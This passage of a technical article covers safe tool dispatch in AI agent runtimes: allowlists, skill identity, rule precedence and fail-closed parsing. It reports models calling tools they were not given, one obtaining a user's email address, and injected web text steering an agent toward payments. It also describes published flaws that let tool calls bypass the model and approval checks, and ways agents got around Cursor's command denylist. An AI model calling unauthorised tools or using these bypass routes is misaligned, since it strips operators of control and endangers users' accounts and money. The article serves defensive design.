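Czapla switched that check off to see how models behave without it, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool for reading web pages. After a short conversation suggested that another function was available, the model called that function and it ran. Sonnet 4.5 made the same kind of call, and Haiku 4.5 did so about half the time. In a separate example, Sonnet was allowed only to list GitHub issues over a connection using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. It called a different function on the same connection and obtained Czapla's email address.

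Gemini and Grok models tried to call a missing tool in a more artificial test, where the conversation already contained a successful call to that tool. A reopened conversation could have the same effect without an attacker if it contains a successful call to a skill that an administrator has since disabled.

These calls are rare. Czapla notes that models refuse nearly every time, and that adding one exclamation mark to his test turned a call into a refusal. The missing check is therefore hard to discover, since a developer could try a dozen prompts and see only refusals. The models he tested are now several releases old, and newer ones may make fewer such calls, but a dispatcher with a closed registry works regardless of how often they happen.

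The fix took a few lines in each of Answer.AI's three libraries, which now look up only the tools the developer has given the model. With the check on, Sonnet 4.5 attempted the call, received an error and told the user that it didn't have the function. Grok 4.1 Fast received the same kind of error but guessed that the tool might have reached a usage limit and planned to retry on the next turn. The error message should therefore make clear that the tool is unavailable for this task.

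Czapla also asks model providers to blank out any tool name that wasn't on the list they received. That would be a useful backstop for developers who forget the check. But a provider sees only the list sent with the request, so it can't tell if an administrator has since disabled one of those skills.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, searched even more widely for a requested tool. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2915* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, PraisonAI first checked the agent's declared tools and then a shared registry. If neither contained the requested name, it ran any function with that name that it found in its own module or the main program. An agent could therefore delete records if the application's main program contained a helper function for deleting them.

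PraisonAI did not check whether a requested tool was among the agent's declared tools. It had an allowlist check that could have stopped calls to undeclared tools, but there was no list by default, and the software treated a missing list as permission for everything. The project's own tests confirmed that undeclared names passed the approval step, as if this were normal behaviour. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and version 4.6.37 fixes it.

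An agent runtime should check each requested tool name against the list of tools that the particular agent has declared. *fix(agents): validate LLMAgent tool dispatch against declared tools list* (hurui200320, 2026) reported that the runtime of CleverActors, another agent framework, instead compared names with all eight built-in tools. An agent configured only to read files could therefore also write them or send web requests. The proposed fix compares the name with the agent's own list, returns an error if it's absent and lets the agent carry on.

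A colleague replied that the report was probably wrong, because a later function already checked an allowed list, but kept the proposed check anyway. That seems wise because, according to hurui200320, the runtime creates a temporary agent for each call and fills its tool list with the name the model has just requested. A later check against that list would compare the request with itself.

### Who made the request

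Even with the right list, the dispatcher may run a call that the model never made. Langroid, a framework for building agents, lets a developer register a tool that the agent can execute but that the model receives no instructions to use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2579* (2026) reports that anyone with access to the chat could run such a tool directly, though developers could reasonably assume that users couldn't. Langroid's dispatch code didn't check whether a tool request came from the model or the user, even though another part of Langroid already distinguished between them. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 and was fixed in version 0.65.3.

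This omission would be worse in a browser agent. If the dispatcher looked for tool requests in every message, including the web page text that `read-page` returns, text on a page could trigger a tool call without manipulating the model.

The CoreBreak flaws, made public in July and August 2026, also allowed tools to run without a model turn. One was in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore harness, a hosted service that runs agents for developers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that the service could execute a tool call supplied by an authenticated caller, bypassing the model and the security controls around it. The service did not check whether the call came from the model. Since 31 July, it has rejected tool calls that a caller supplies in the final message of a request, before they reach the agent.

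The harness's tool list still worked throughout, so a caller could run only the tools that the developer had configured, and a harness without tools couldn't run any. This is a good reason to check the name and the source separately, since the list limited the damage when nothing checked the source.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, leaves developers to manage similar behaviour. Its Python version trusts the conversation history an application supplies. If the history ends with a tool call, the toolkit runs that tool on the next invocation without consulting the model. This is probably convenient for resuming an agent that stopped between requesting a tool and running it. According to the documentation, developers should build the history only from their own application's records. If they must accept history from outside, they should remove tool calls from the end until the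 last message contains none.

The same documentation warns that this cleaning blocks only the direct route to the tools. An outsider's text can still contain a false tool result, which the model may treat as real. The expenses agent's runtime should keep the history in storage that only the runtime can write to, so that web pages and other programs can't add entries.

The CoreBreak flaw in Google's ADK involved the approval step. ADK lets a developer require a person's confirmation before a tool runs; Google's example is a tool named `reimburse`. The agent pauses, the user answers, and the runtime resumes the call. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ADK omitted three checks when it processed the answer:

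- whether the tool was registered to the agent that was running
- whether the tool required confirmation in the first place
- whether the arguments matched those of the original call

An attacker who could add events to the session history could forge a confirmation and run a tool that the agent wasn't supposed to have. Google gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Action1's *CVE-2026-18236* reports that Google has released an update that validates confirmations more strictly.

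The approval step had become a second way into the dispatcher, with fewer checks than the normal one. A safer design stores the waiting call where only the runtime can change it and accepts only "yes" or "no" to that call from the user, so the answer can't introduce a new tool or new arguments. The runtime should still recheck the skill's status before it resumes.

Requests can also come from code that is already running. Vercel publishes software that connects an application to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, inside a sandbox. A relay lets the agent use tools outside the sandbox, such as ones that look up secrets or deploy software. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026) describes how the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, so other code in the sandbox could use those tools by including the path in its command line. INCIBE's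 *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same flaw in the version for OpenCode, another coding agent.

The fix for Codex, in version 1.0.29, is a good example of how to check where a call came from. The software watches the model's output and, when the model requests a tool, creates an authorisation for that tool name and those exact arguments. Each authorisation lets one matching request through the relay and expires after a short time. If a script repeats the request, changes an argument or names another tool, the relay rejects the call.

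This matters for skills because an active skill's script can also request tool calls. Suppose the employee approves `export-table` and its script then requests `pay-invoice`. The status check would block that request, but the script could also request `navigate`, which is always available, and open a page in the employee's signed-in browser. One-time authorisations would block this request too, because the model never made it.

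Some runtimes deliberately let code call tools. In OpenAI's programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, which saves a model turn for each call. Developers specify which callers each tool accepts. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends that the model call tools directly for actions that change something or need approval, to keep the limits of the user's authorisation clear. A runtime for skills could use a similar setting to let a script in `export-table` call `read-page` but not the tool that sends webmail.

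Verifying the source of a tool call doesn't protect against prompt injection. If the model follows a stranger's injected instruction and requests `pay-invoice`, the request comes from the model and would match a one-time authorisation, so only a check of the skill's status can stop the call.

### Restricting what the model can write

Developers can also try to prevent the model from writing bad requests. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model compiles the tools' schemas into a grammar and blocks every next token that would break it. If the grammar allows only `read-page` and `load_skill` as tool names, the model can't write `pay-invoice` in the name field, whatever instructions a web page contains.

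This probably prevents many mistakes. In Iyer's collection of errors, models invented tools far less often when the provider's interface held them to the supplied schemas. But developers need to check what their provider constrains. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises validation of both tool names and inputs when a developer marks a tool as strict. OpenAI describes its strict setting as a guarantee about the arguments, on supported models and configurations. According to *Strict tool calling*, strict mode in mistral.rs, a program for running models on one's own hardware, constrains only the arguments, after the model has chosen a strict tool.

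Czapla also ran into practical limits when he tried the method on Anthropic's service in February 2026. The service rejected his 100 tools because they had 80 optional parameters in total and the limit was 24. After he made every parameter required, the service rejected them again because it supported at most 20 strict tools. Twenty tools still produced too large a grammar. Fifteen worked, but they took a minute to compile and doubled the model's response time. A single tool took about half a minute to compile.

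Anthropic has since made strict tool use generally available, and the feature's numerical limits may have changed. The February limit would have been too low for Anthropic's 27 default browser tools. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says the service now keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, so an agent with a stable set of tools should rarely have to wait for compilation. Loading a skill can change that set by adding tools, which can require a new grammar.

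Even without these limits, constrained decoding couldn't replace the dispatcher's check. It has no effect on requests that don't come from the model, as in the Langroid, AgentCore and ADK cases. It also applies only while the model is writing, so it can't block a call if an administrator disables `export-table` after the model requests it but before the employee approves the call.

General tools such as `run_skill_script` cause another problem because they take the skill's name as an argument. If the schema accepts any text there, it accepts `pay-invoice` even when that skill is disabled. The developer can list the permitted skills in the schema instead, but then has to update it whenever a skill's status changes, and the dispatcher still has to catch requests made under the old schema.

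Constraining the tool name can also replace one mistake with another. OpenAI's models use constrained decoding by default, so when Czapla's test encouraged GPT-5.2 to call a missing tool, it could only call the one tool it had, which read web pages. In one run, it called that tool with an empty address. In another, it fetched the same example page nine times before running out of permitted calls. Neither run did any harm, but a browser agent's permitted tools include clicking and typing in pages where the user is signed in. For such an agent, a clear refusal from the dispatcher may be safer than a grammar that steers the model to another tool.

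## How allowlists name and match tools

The dispatcher refuses `coupon-finder` because the skill isn't on the allowlist. This check assumes that the runtime can determine whether a requested skill is on a list. An allowlist contains the skills that may run, and the runtime refuses all others, whereas a denylist contains only the skills to refuse. The two can give the same results for skills that an administrator has considered, but nobody has considered `coupon-finder`, so a denylist would let it run.

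Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once let users list shell commands that the agent must not run without permission. Information Security Buzz reports that Backslash Research found at least four ways for a compromised agent to get around the list, and that Cursor decided to retire it in version 1.3. Four more entries might have blocked those four methods, but not any that the researchers had missed.

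An allowlist can fail too, if an entry permits more than its author realised. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, Claude Code before version 1.0.4 could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user, because its built-in list of safe commands was too broad. Users with automatic updates turned on received the fix automatically.

### Names that match too much or too little

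One tool can have several names. Claude Code's bundled `code-review` skill also runs under the alias `review`, so a runtime that compared only the text of a request with a deny rule for `code-review` would miss a request for `review`. A tool's display label can also differ from its name in permission rules. Claude Code's transcript shows "Stop Task" for the tool that rules call `TaskStop`, and a rule that uses the label matches nothing. Claude Code prints a startup warning when a deny rule contains such a label. Without the warning, an administrator could easily believe that the rule was working.

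Sometimes the runtime creates the second name. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a bug in Codex in which MCP tools had one name format if the agent loaded them directly and another if it deferred loading them. Since April 2026, Codex has registered them all in one format.

Several tools can also share one name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports name collisions between 775 tools from the 1,470 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that researchers started. These servers are programs that supply tools over the protocol, and 32 of them had a tool named `search`. The MCP specification says only that tool names should be unique within a server. It also warns developers not to rely on the name a server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. A runtime therefore has to add a prefix that it controls to each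 tool name. Claude Code builds the prefix from the name the user gave the server when configuring it.

The protocol recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` can be different tools. Docker's *Permissions*, which documents the rules for Docker's own agent software, says that matching ignores case, so an allow rule for one of those tools would approve both.

Two skill names can look identical but fail to match if one contains a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen, so a person could approve a skill they mistake for one they know. Claude Code doesn't load a skill from outside a plugin if its folder name contains such a character, a control character or one that reverses the direction of text. When it checks whether a skill downloaded from the user's online account has the same name as a local command, it also ignores case and spacing, and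 treats fullwidth letters as ordinary ones. Look-alike letters from other alphabets still count as different, and Anthropic relies on a label in the menu to show which skill came from the account. Accepting only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens in skill names would be stricter, with little downside for most skills.

Wildcards let one rule cover many names, usually with an asterisk that stands for any text. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` covers the `ls` command, which lists files, while `Bash(ls*)` without the space also covers `lsof`, a different program. Docker's documentation describes `github_*` as matching any GitHub tool, but the pattern would match any tool whose name starts with `github_`, whatever its source.

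A wildcard in an allow rule also approves tools that don't exist yet. This loses much of the advantage of an allowlist, since nobody could have considered those tools when writing the rule. MCP servers can change their tools at any time, and 226 of the servers in Microsoft's survey declared that they might.

A rule can also depend on a tool's arguments, for example by blocking a file-writing tool only when the path is in a system folder. Such rules miss equivalent values. Claude Code compares the value exactly as the model wrote it, so a rule against the model alias `opus` doesn't match a request that gives the full model identifier. If the request omits the argument, the rule doesn't match, even if the tool defaults to the forbidden value.

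### One identity for each request

Most of these problems become easier if the runtime works out which skill a request refers to before it checks any rules. It first rejects names containing characters it doesn't accept. It then finds the exact name in the registry, where an alias is a separate entry pointing to the same skill. This gives the skill one canonical identity, which the runtime and all its rules use to refer to it. The runtime compares the rules with this identity and runs the registry entry it has already found, because a second lookup might find a different skill.

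Claude Code does something similar with files. It works out where a path leads and checks the rules, then confirms that the path still leads to the same place when it opens the file.

A skill's identity needs to include its source, because the same name can come to refer to a different skill. In Claude Code, a personal skill takes precedence over a project skill with the same name, and an organisation's skill takes precedence over both. A project can also replace the bundled `code-review` skill by supplying its own. An allow rule for `Skill(code-review)` doesn't include a source, so it would probably apply to the replacement, even though the user who wrote it meant Anthropic's version.

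Claude Code reserves the prefix `anthropic-skills:` for the full names of skills downloaded from the user's online account, and it doesn't load a local skill folder that claims the prefix. If a plugin is named `anthropic-skills` and contains a skill that clashes with a downloaded one, Claude Code runs the downloaded skill when the full name is used. The rule `Skill(anthropic-skills *)` approves every skill with the prefix, but `Skill(anthropic *)` approves none of them.

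A skill's version matters as much as its source because the skill can change after approval. Claude Code applies edits to a local skill's instructions in the same session, and it updates downloaded skills while a session is running. Its skill rules contain a name and sometimes arguments, but no version. If an administrator approves `export-table` on Monday and its author rewrites the script on Thursday, the approval applies to a script the administrator has never seen.

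A runtime can detect changes to an approved skill by storing a fingerprint of the skill's files with the approval, calculated so that any edit changes it. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the runtime treats the skill as unlisted until someone approves the new version. This makes more work for the administrator, who may start approving updates without reading them.

### How Claude Code's rules combine

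Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a more specific rule gets no priority. If an administrator denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands for Amazon's cloud, a user can't make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`.

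Deny rules override allow rules. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants an exception, but it makes the rules easier to audit, because an administrator can read the deny rules alone and know what they block. Deny rules also take precedence across settings files, so if any file denies a tool, no other file can allow it.

Docker checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Docker and Claude Code both block a call that matches a deny rule and an allow rule. When a call matches an allow rule and an ask rule, Claude Code prompts the user, while Docker runs the call. An administrator who copied rules from Claude Code to Docker could therefore lose a confirmation step without seeing an error.

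Claude Code's allow rules are pre-approvals rather than a strict allowlist, because a call that matches no rule usually leads to a prompt, not a refusal. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any call that would otherwise need a prompt, which is much closer to an allowlist. The rules for `/cd`, the command that moves a session to another folder, are a true allowlist. Once a user writes one allow rule for `/cd`, Claude Code refuses every folder that no allow rule matches.

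Claude Code also matches deny rules more broadly than allow rules, as the table shows.

| What the rule names | As an allow rule | As a deny rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `deploy`, when a subfolder has its own `deploy` skill | Matches only the skill's own name or the name in the request | Also blocks the subfolder's skill |
| Every tool on every MCP server | Claude Code ignores the rule | Blocks them all |
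| Any tool whose argument has a certain value | Not available in this general form | Blocks calls with that value |
| A file that the agent reaches through a symbolic link | The link and its target must both match | Either match is enough |
| A folder pattern such as `secrets/**` | Applies only directly under the current folder | Applies at any depth below it |
| A rule in a project's shared settings file | Applies once the user trusts the folder | Applies immediately |

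The difference is sensible because an allow rule that is too narrow makes the user see an unnecessary prompt, while a deny rule that is too narrow may let a tool run that the administrator meant to block.

The first row of the table describes a fix in Claude Code 2.1.260. Suppose a repository has a `deploy` skill at its top level and another in the `apps/web` folder, which Claude Code lists as `apps/web:deploy`. Before this version, a rule denying `Skill(deploy)` didn't block the second skill, because Claude Code didn't compare the rule's short name with the last part of the longer one. The rule now blocks both. Administrators can no longer use it to block only the top-level skill, but those who deny `deploy` most likely mean every skill with that name.

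Hooks can block a call but can't override a deny rule. A mod, another kind of extension that a user can install, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. An administrator who wants the rule to hold by default therefore needs managed settings or one of those logins.

### Rules about shell commands

Matching a shell command against a text pattern is much less reliable than comparing two skill identities. A skill's name refers to one entry in a registry, but a shell command is code, and people can write the same action in many ways.

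Claude Code takes several steps to narrow the gap. It splits a line containing several commands and requires permission for each one. It removes a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, that run another command. If it can't fully parse a line, or if the line is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.

Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for Bash "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule covers the command as the model usually writes it. If the model starts the same program another way, the rule doesn't match, and the remaining rules and the permission mode determine what happens. Anthropic also calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments fragile, such as a rule meant to limit a download command to one website. For limits that don't depend on how a command is written, it directs users to the sandbox.

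Allow rules for commands have a different weakness, since many programs exist to run other programs. A rule that allows Python with any arguments in practice allows anything Python can do. Similarly, a rule that allows a tool for running commands inside a development environment, with any arguments, allows any command the tool can run. Anthropic advises users to name the inner command in the rule as well.

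A tool with a different name may also be able to do the same things. In Claude Code, a Bash rule doesn't restrict the separate PowerShell tool. On Windows machines with Git Bash, Anthropic therefore made any Bash deny rule turn PowerShell off, unless the user chooses to keep it. Denying even one `git` command removes a whole shell without warning, but otherwise the model could avoid the rule by using PowerShell.

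Leaving the command line off the expenses agent's allowlist would be much better than using a pattern to forbid commands that contain `pay-invoice`. An agent that prepares expense claims probably doesn't need the command line.

### Five rules and six requests

Suppose the expenses agent's runtime identifies each skill by source, name and version. The source is `company` for skills from the administrator and `shared` for skills from the folder that several programs share. Another program has recently added its own `export-table` to the shared folder. The company's `export-table` keeps the short name, so a request for the shared one must include its source.

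The administrator writes these rules:

```
allow  company/read-page@4
allow  company/export-table@2
allow  company/pay-invoice@7
deny   */pay-*
deny   */export-table   when overwrite = true
```

The number after `@` is a version, and a rule without one applies to every version. The third rule is left over from last year, when the company still used `pay-invoice`. The runtime checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and refuses anything that matches neither. We assume the agent has loaded every skill it requests, so only the rules affect the outcome.

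| Request | Identity | Matching rules | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read-page` | `company/read-page@4` | First allow | Permitted |
| `export-table`, overwrite false | `company/export-table@2` | Second allow | Permitted |
| `export-table`, overwrite true | `company/export-table@2` | Second allow, second deny | Refused |
| `settle-bill`, an alias of `pay-invoice` | `company/pay-invoice@7` | Third allow, first deny | Refused |
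| `coupon-finder` | `shared/coupon-finder@1` | None | Refused |
| `shared/export-table`, overwrite false | `shared/export-table@5` | None | Refused |

If the administrator deleted the allow rules and relied on the two deny rules as a denylist, `coupon-finder` and the shared `export-table` would both run. If the most specific rule took priority, the payment would go through, because the old allow rule names `pay-invoice` exactly and the deny rule uses wildcards.

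The runtime has to resolve an alias to the skill's name before matching it against the rules. The text `settle-bill` matches none of the five rules. A strict allowlist would still refuse it, but a runtime that asks the user about unmatched calls would show the employee a payment prompt for a skill the administrator has disabled.

The last deny rule fails if the model leaves out `overwrite` and the script treats a missing value as true. The rule doesn't match, so the script replaces the old file. The runtime could fill in default values before it checks the rules, or the administrator could allow `export-table` only when `overwrite` is explicitly false, which makes the condition an allowlist too.

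### The cost of strict lists

Someone has to maintain the list. When the company releases version 3 of `export-table`, the agent can't use it until the administrator adds it, and an employee with a deadline may have to build the spreadsheet by hand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

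To avoid blocking work, many products ask the user about anything that isn't on the list, but people soon stop reading the questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

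The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. But the fall during a session is what fatigue would produce, and other research is consistent with that explanation. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command.

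Tired users also write bad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. After each such click, the product prompts for fewer actions, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as silently widening what the user trusts.

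One response is to make each approval narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, while the ordinary version approved the whole tool. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties approvals to an action's effects, and its designs completed all 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated approvers answered those prompts, so the result shows that a secure design can work with few prompts but doesn't show whether tired people would answer them well.

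Asking users to write general rules in advance has worked less well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants reviewed each action separately. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under these rules.

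Another approach replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It reviews commands better than a tired person does, but it would still have missed about one in nine. Cursor warns that its own classifier is not a security boundary. Claude Code checks its permission rules before running the classifier, and it temporarily ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code so that these rules can't bypass the review.

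These drawbacks are much smaller for a list of skills than for a list of shell commands. The expenses agent has a handful of skills, and the administrator has to revisit the list only when someone installs or updates one. The runtime can also refuse an unlisted skill without asking the employee, who would have no good basis for approving `coupon-finder` in the middle of an expense claim. It then prompts the employee only about permitted skills whose effects vary from one use to the next, such as `export-table` when it writes a file.

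## Failing closed when input is malformed or a check breaks

An allowlist protects the employee only if the runtime can read it and finish checking each request against it. If a settings file contains a stray comma, a skill's manifest doesn't parse, or the company's policy service doesn't respond, the runtime can't evaluate the request. It then either refuses the request, which is called failing closed, or permits it, which is called failing open.

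In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described failing closed as "fail-safe defaults", the principle that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argued for it partly because people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly denied. If a mechanism that grants permission breaks, the person it turns away complains, whereas a broken mechanism for excluding people lets the wrong person in, and ordinary use may never reveal the fault.

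Failing fast and degrading gracefully are easy to confuse with failing closed or open, but neither determines what happens to a particular request. A program fails fast if it stops as soon as it finds a fault, usually at start-up. A runtime that refuses to start with a broken settings file still needs a rule for what to do if a policy service stops responding later. A program degrades gracefully if it keeps working with fewer functions. It can fail closed or open in doing so, depending on what it drops. If it drops a broken permission, the agent can do less than the administrator intended, but if it drops a broken restriction, the agent can do more.

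### Eight failures

| Failure | Closed response | In the expenses example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manifest doesn't parse | Leave the skill unregistered and report the error | `export-table` is missing until someone fixes it |
| A restriction field is misspelt | Reject the manifest and name the field | `pay-invoice` doesn't load |
| The allowlist is missing | Stop at start-up, or permit no skills | The agent reports that it has no skill policy |
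| The allowlist is empty | Permit no skills | The browser tools work, but no skill does |
| The tool name is unknown | Refuse, without trying similar names | `export-tables` fails |
| The arguments don't fit the schema | Refuse, without guessing what the model meant | `overwrite: "maybe"` fails |
| The policy service doesn't answer in time | Refuse the calls that depend on its answer | `export-table` can't write a file |
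| A check crashes halfway | Refuse | The request fails and the crash goes into the log |

The dispatcher described earlier handles unknown names and bad arguments. The other failures, which affect the rules or the checking code, are easier to miss because an ordinary request can trigger them.

### A missing list and an empty list

An empty allowlist is an instruction to permit nothing, but a missing one might mean that the administrator never wanted one, that a file failed to load or that someone misspelt the setting's name. Products differ in how they handle both cases.

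Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes `allowedMcpServers`, a list of the MCP servers that Claude Code may use. If the list is not set, Claude Code allows every server. If it is empty, Claude Code allows only the organisation's own servers and some built-in ones. Cline, another coding agent, has a similar setting, `allowedMCPServers`, for servers on a user's own machine, but it applies no restriction if the list is either omitted or empty. An administrator who removed the last approved server from Cline's list would therefore allow all local servers, and would need a separate setting to block them.

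The AI SDK function `filterActiveTools()`, which limits the tools sent to a model, returns the original set of tools if its list is undefined. This default is reasonable for shortening a prompt, but it becomes a problem if a developer takes the list from a policy file and the list is absent, because the model then receives every tool. The compiler doesn't catch this because the function's type signature accepts either an array or `undefined`. PraisonAI's approval check had the same default, so a missing list permitted everything.

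A small difference in code is enough to produce each behaviour. These three Python checks look similar:

| Check | List missing (`None`) | List empty (`[]`) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `if allowed and skill not in allowed: refuse()` | Skill runs | Skill runs |
| `if allowed is not None and skill not in allowed: refuse()` | Skill runs | Refused |
| `if skill not in allowed: refuse()` | Python raises an error | Refused |

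The top check fails because Python treats both `None` and an empty list as false. The bottom check is the safest, provided the runtime treats the error as a refusal.

If an administrator deletes the last item from a YAML list but leaves the line `allowed-skills:`, the value is null, not an empty list. A runtime that treats null as missing may then permit every skill, even though the administrator had just removed a permission.

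Documentation can explain the difference, but every developer who uses the list then has to remember it. A type can make the compiler check it instead:

```
SkillPolicy =
    AllowAll                    # an administrator must write this out
  | AllowOnly(set of skills)    # the set may be empty

load_policy(file) -> SkillPolicy or error
```

`SkillPolicy` has no value that means "missing". If the file is absent, `load_policy` returns an error, which the runtime must handle once, at start-up. The dispatcher accepts only a `SkillPolicy`, so it can't treat an absent list as permission. An organisation that wants no restrictions must explicitly write `AllowAll`, which an auditor can search for.

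### Manifests that lose their restrictions

A single unquoted colon can stop a skill's manifest from parsing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still loads such a skill, but with no fields set. The user can still run it by typing its name, but the model has no description to help it choose the skill. The parse error appears only in the debugging output, although a separate validation command can find the broken files.

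This is convenient when the typing mistake is in a harmless skill. But suppose `pay-invoice` has `disable-model-invocation: true` in its manifest, so that only a person can start it, and its author adds a colon to the description. If Claude Code sets none of the fields, the restriction is presumably lost too, and the model could invoke the skill. The loss of the restriction is an inference, because Anthropic describes the empty fields without discussing restrictions.

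The same mistake would also remove the skill's `allowed-tools` pre-approvals, which is safe because the user only sees more prompts. The same parsing rule therefore fails closed for the manifest's permission but open for its restriction.

A misspelt field is even harder to notice, because the rest of the manifest works. Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognise and reports no error. Nearly all its field names use hyphens, but `when_to_use` has underscores, so an author could easily write `disable_model_invocation` instead of `disable-model-invocation`. The skill would load with its name and description intact but, by the same inference, without the restriction. A blank line above the manifest would have a similar effect, since Claude Code looks for the manifest only if its opening marker is on the file's first line.

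Anthropic's upload service for skills is much stricter. It rejects a manifest with any field outside the six in the open standard, and the error names the unexpected field and lists the permitted ones. This catches the misspelling, but it also rejects the correctly spelt `disable-model-invocation`, which isn't in the standard. An author who deletes that line to make the upload succeed also removes the restriction.

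Ignoring unknown fields lets an old runtime load a skill written for a newer one, and lets one product add features without breaking the others. Website certificates keep most of this flexibility by letting the issuer mark an extension as critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical extension, but it can ignore other unknown extensions. A skill format could do the same, ignoring unknown display hints and treating unknown restrictions as errors.

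Until then, an administrator shouldn't rely on the manifest to restrict a skill. Claude Code's `skillOverrides` setting is outside the skill's folder, so a broken manifest can't remove it. But if a user's or project's settings file isn't valid JSON, Anthropic says that Claude Code rejects the whole file and reports the problem. A skill without a `skillOverrides` entry counts as on. Together, these rules suggest that a stray comma could re-enable a skill the user had switched off, so rejecting bad input isn't enough to fail closed when that input contains the restrictions.

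An organisation's managed settings avoid this problem. If the managed settings file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start, even when another administrator's source supplies a valid policy.

### Strict parsing

In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to be strict in what their programs sent and liberal in what they accepted. The advice helped machines with imperfect software communicate, but two programs that accept the same malformed input may interpret it differently.

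*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman, 2010) showed that the organisations issuing website certificates and the browsers checking them could read different site names from the same certificate. Because the two sides did not share a single strict way of reading certificates, an issuer could approve one name while the browser trusted another.

Sassaman, Patterson and other researchers developed this into an approach called language-theoretic security, which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language defined by a grammar. The program should check that the entire input belongs to that language before any other code acts on it, and reject any input that doesn't. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (2012), Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus argued that programs should be definite about what they accept. The approach also favours simple formats, because an algorithm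 can decide whether two simple enough grammars describe exactly the same inputs. No general algorithm can do this for more powerful grammars, so programmers can't always prove that two parsers agree.

Skills have the same problem if an administrator's approval tool and the runtime parse manifests separately. If a manifest contains two `name` fields, the approval tool might use the first and the runtime the last, so the administrator would approve one name while the runtime registered another. Parsers can also interpret a single value differently. Claude Code accepts `yes` as well as `true` in its yes-or-no fields, as older YAML parsers do, but a parser for the current version of YAML reads `yes` as text. Another runtime could therefore load a manifest that sets a restriction to `yes` and find no usable value for it. A strict runtime would reject both manifests, and it would register any skill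 it accepted from the same parsed copy that the administrator approved.

The system should also reject unfinished tool requests instead of repairing them. If the model was writing an amount of 1250 and its output stopped after 12, adding the missing bracket would make the request valid, but the amount would be wrong. Asking the model to send the request again takes one more turn, and the new request goes through every check.

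Strict parsing matters for manifests, settings, tool requests and the web addresses in them, because that text determines what can run. It shouldn't extend to web pages. Browsers accept badly written HTML because the web is full of it, and an agent that rejected every malformed page would be useless.

When Claude Code can't fully parse a shell command, it fails closed by asking for approval. It also fails closed when it can't interpret a path pattern in a file rule. A deny rule still protects the exact path the administrator wrote, while an allow rule approves nothing.

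### When the check breaks

Many organisations put part of their policy in a separate program. In Claude Code, this can be a hook that runs before each tool call and blocks the call by returning exit code 2 when it finishes. If the hook returns any other non-zero code, fails to start or prints invalid JSON, the call goes ahead by default and the user sees an error notice.

By default, a hook that exits with code 1 doesn't block the action, which can surprise someone who writes a security check. Python, for example, returns 1 when a script crashes, so a hook meant to block payments would let them through if it crashed on an unusual invoice number. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `block` for hooks that run a command or call a web service. They should do so for any hook meant to prevent something. The default is better for a hook that only formats files.

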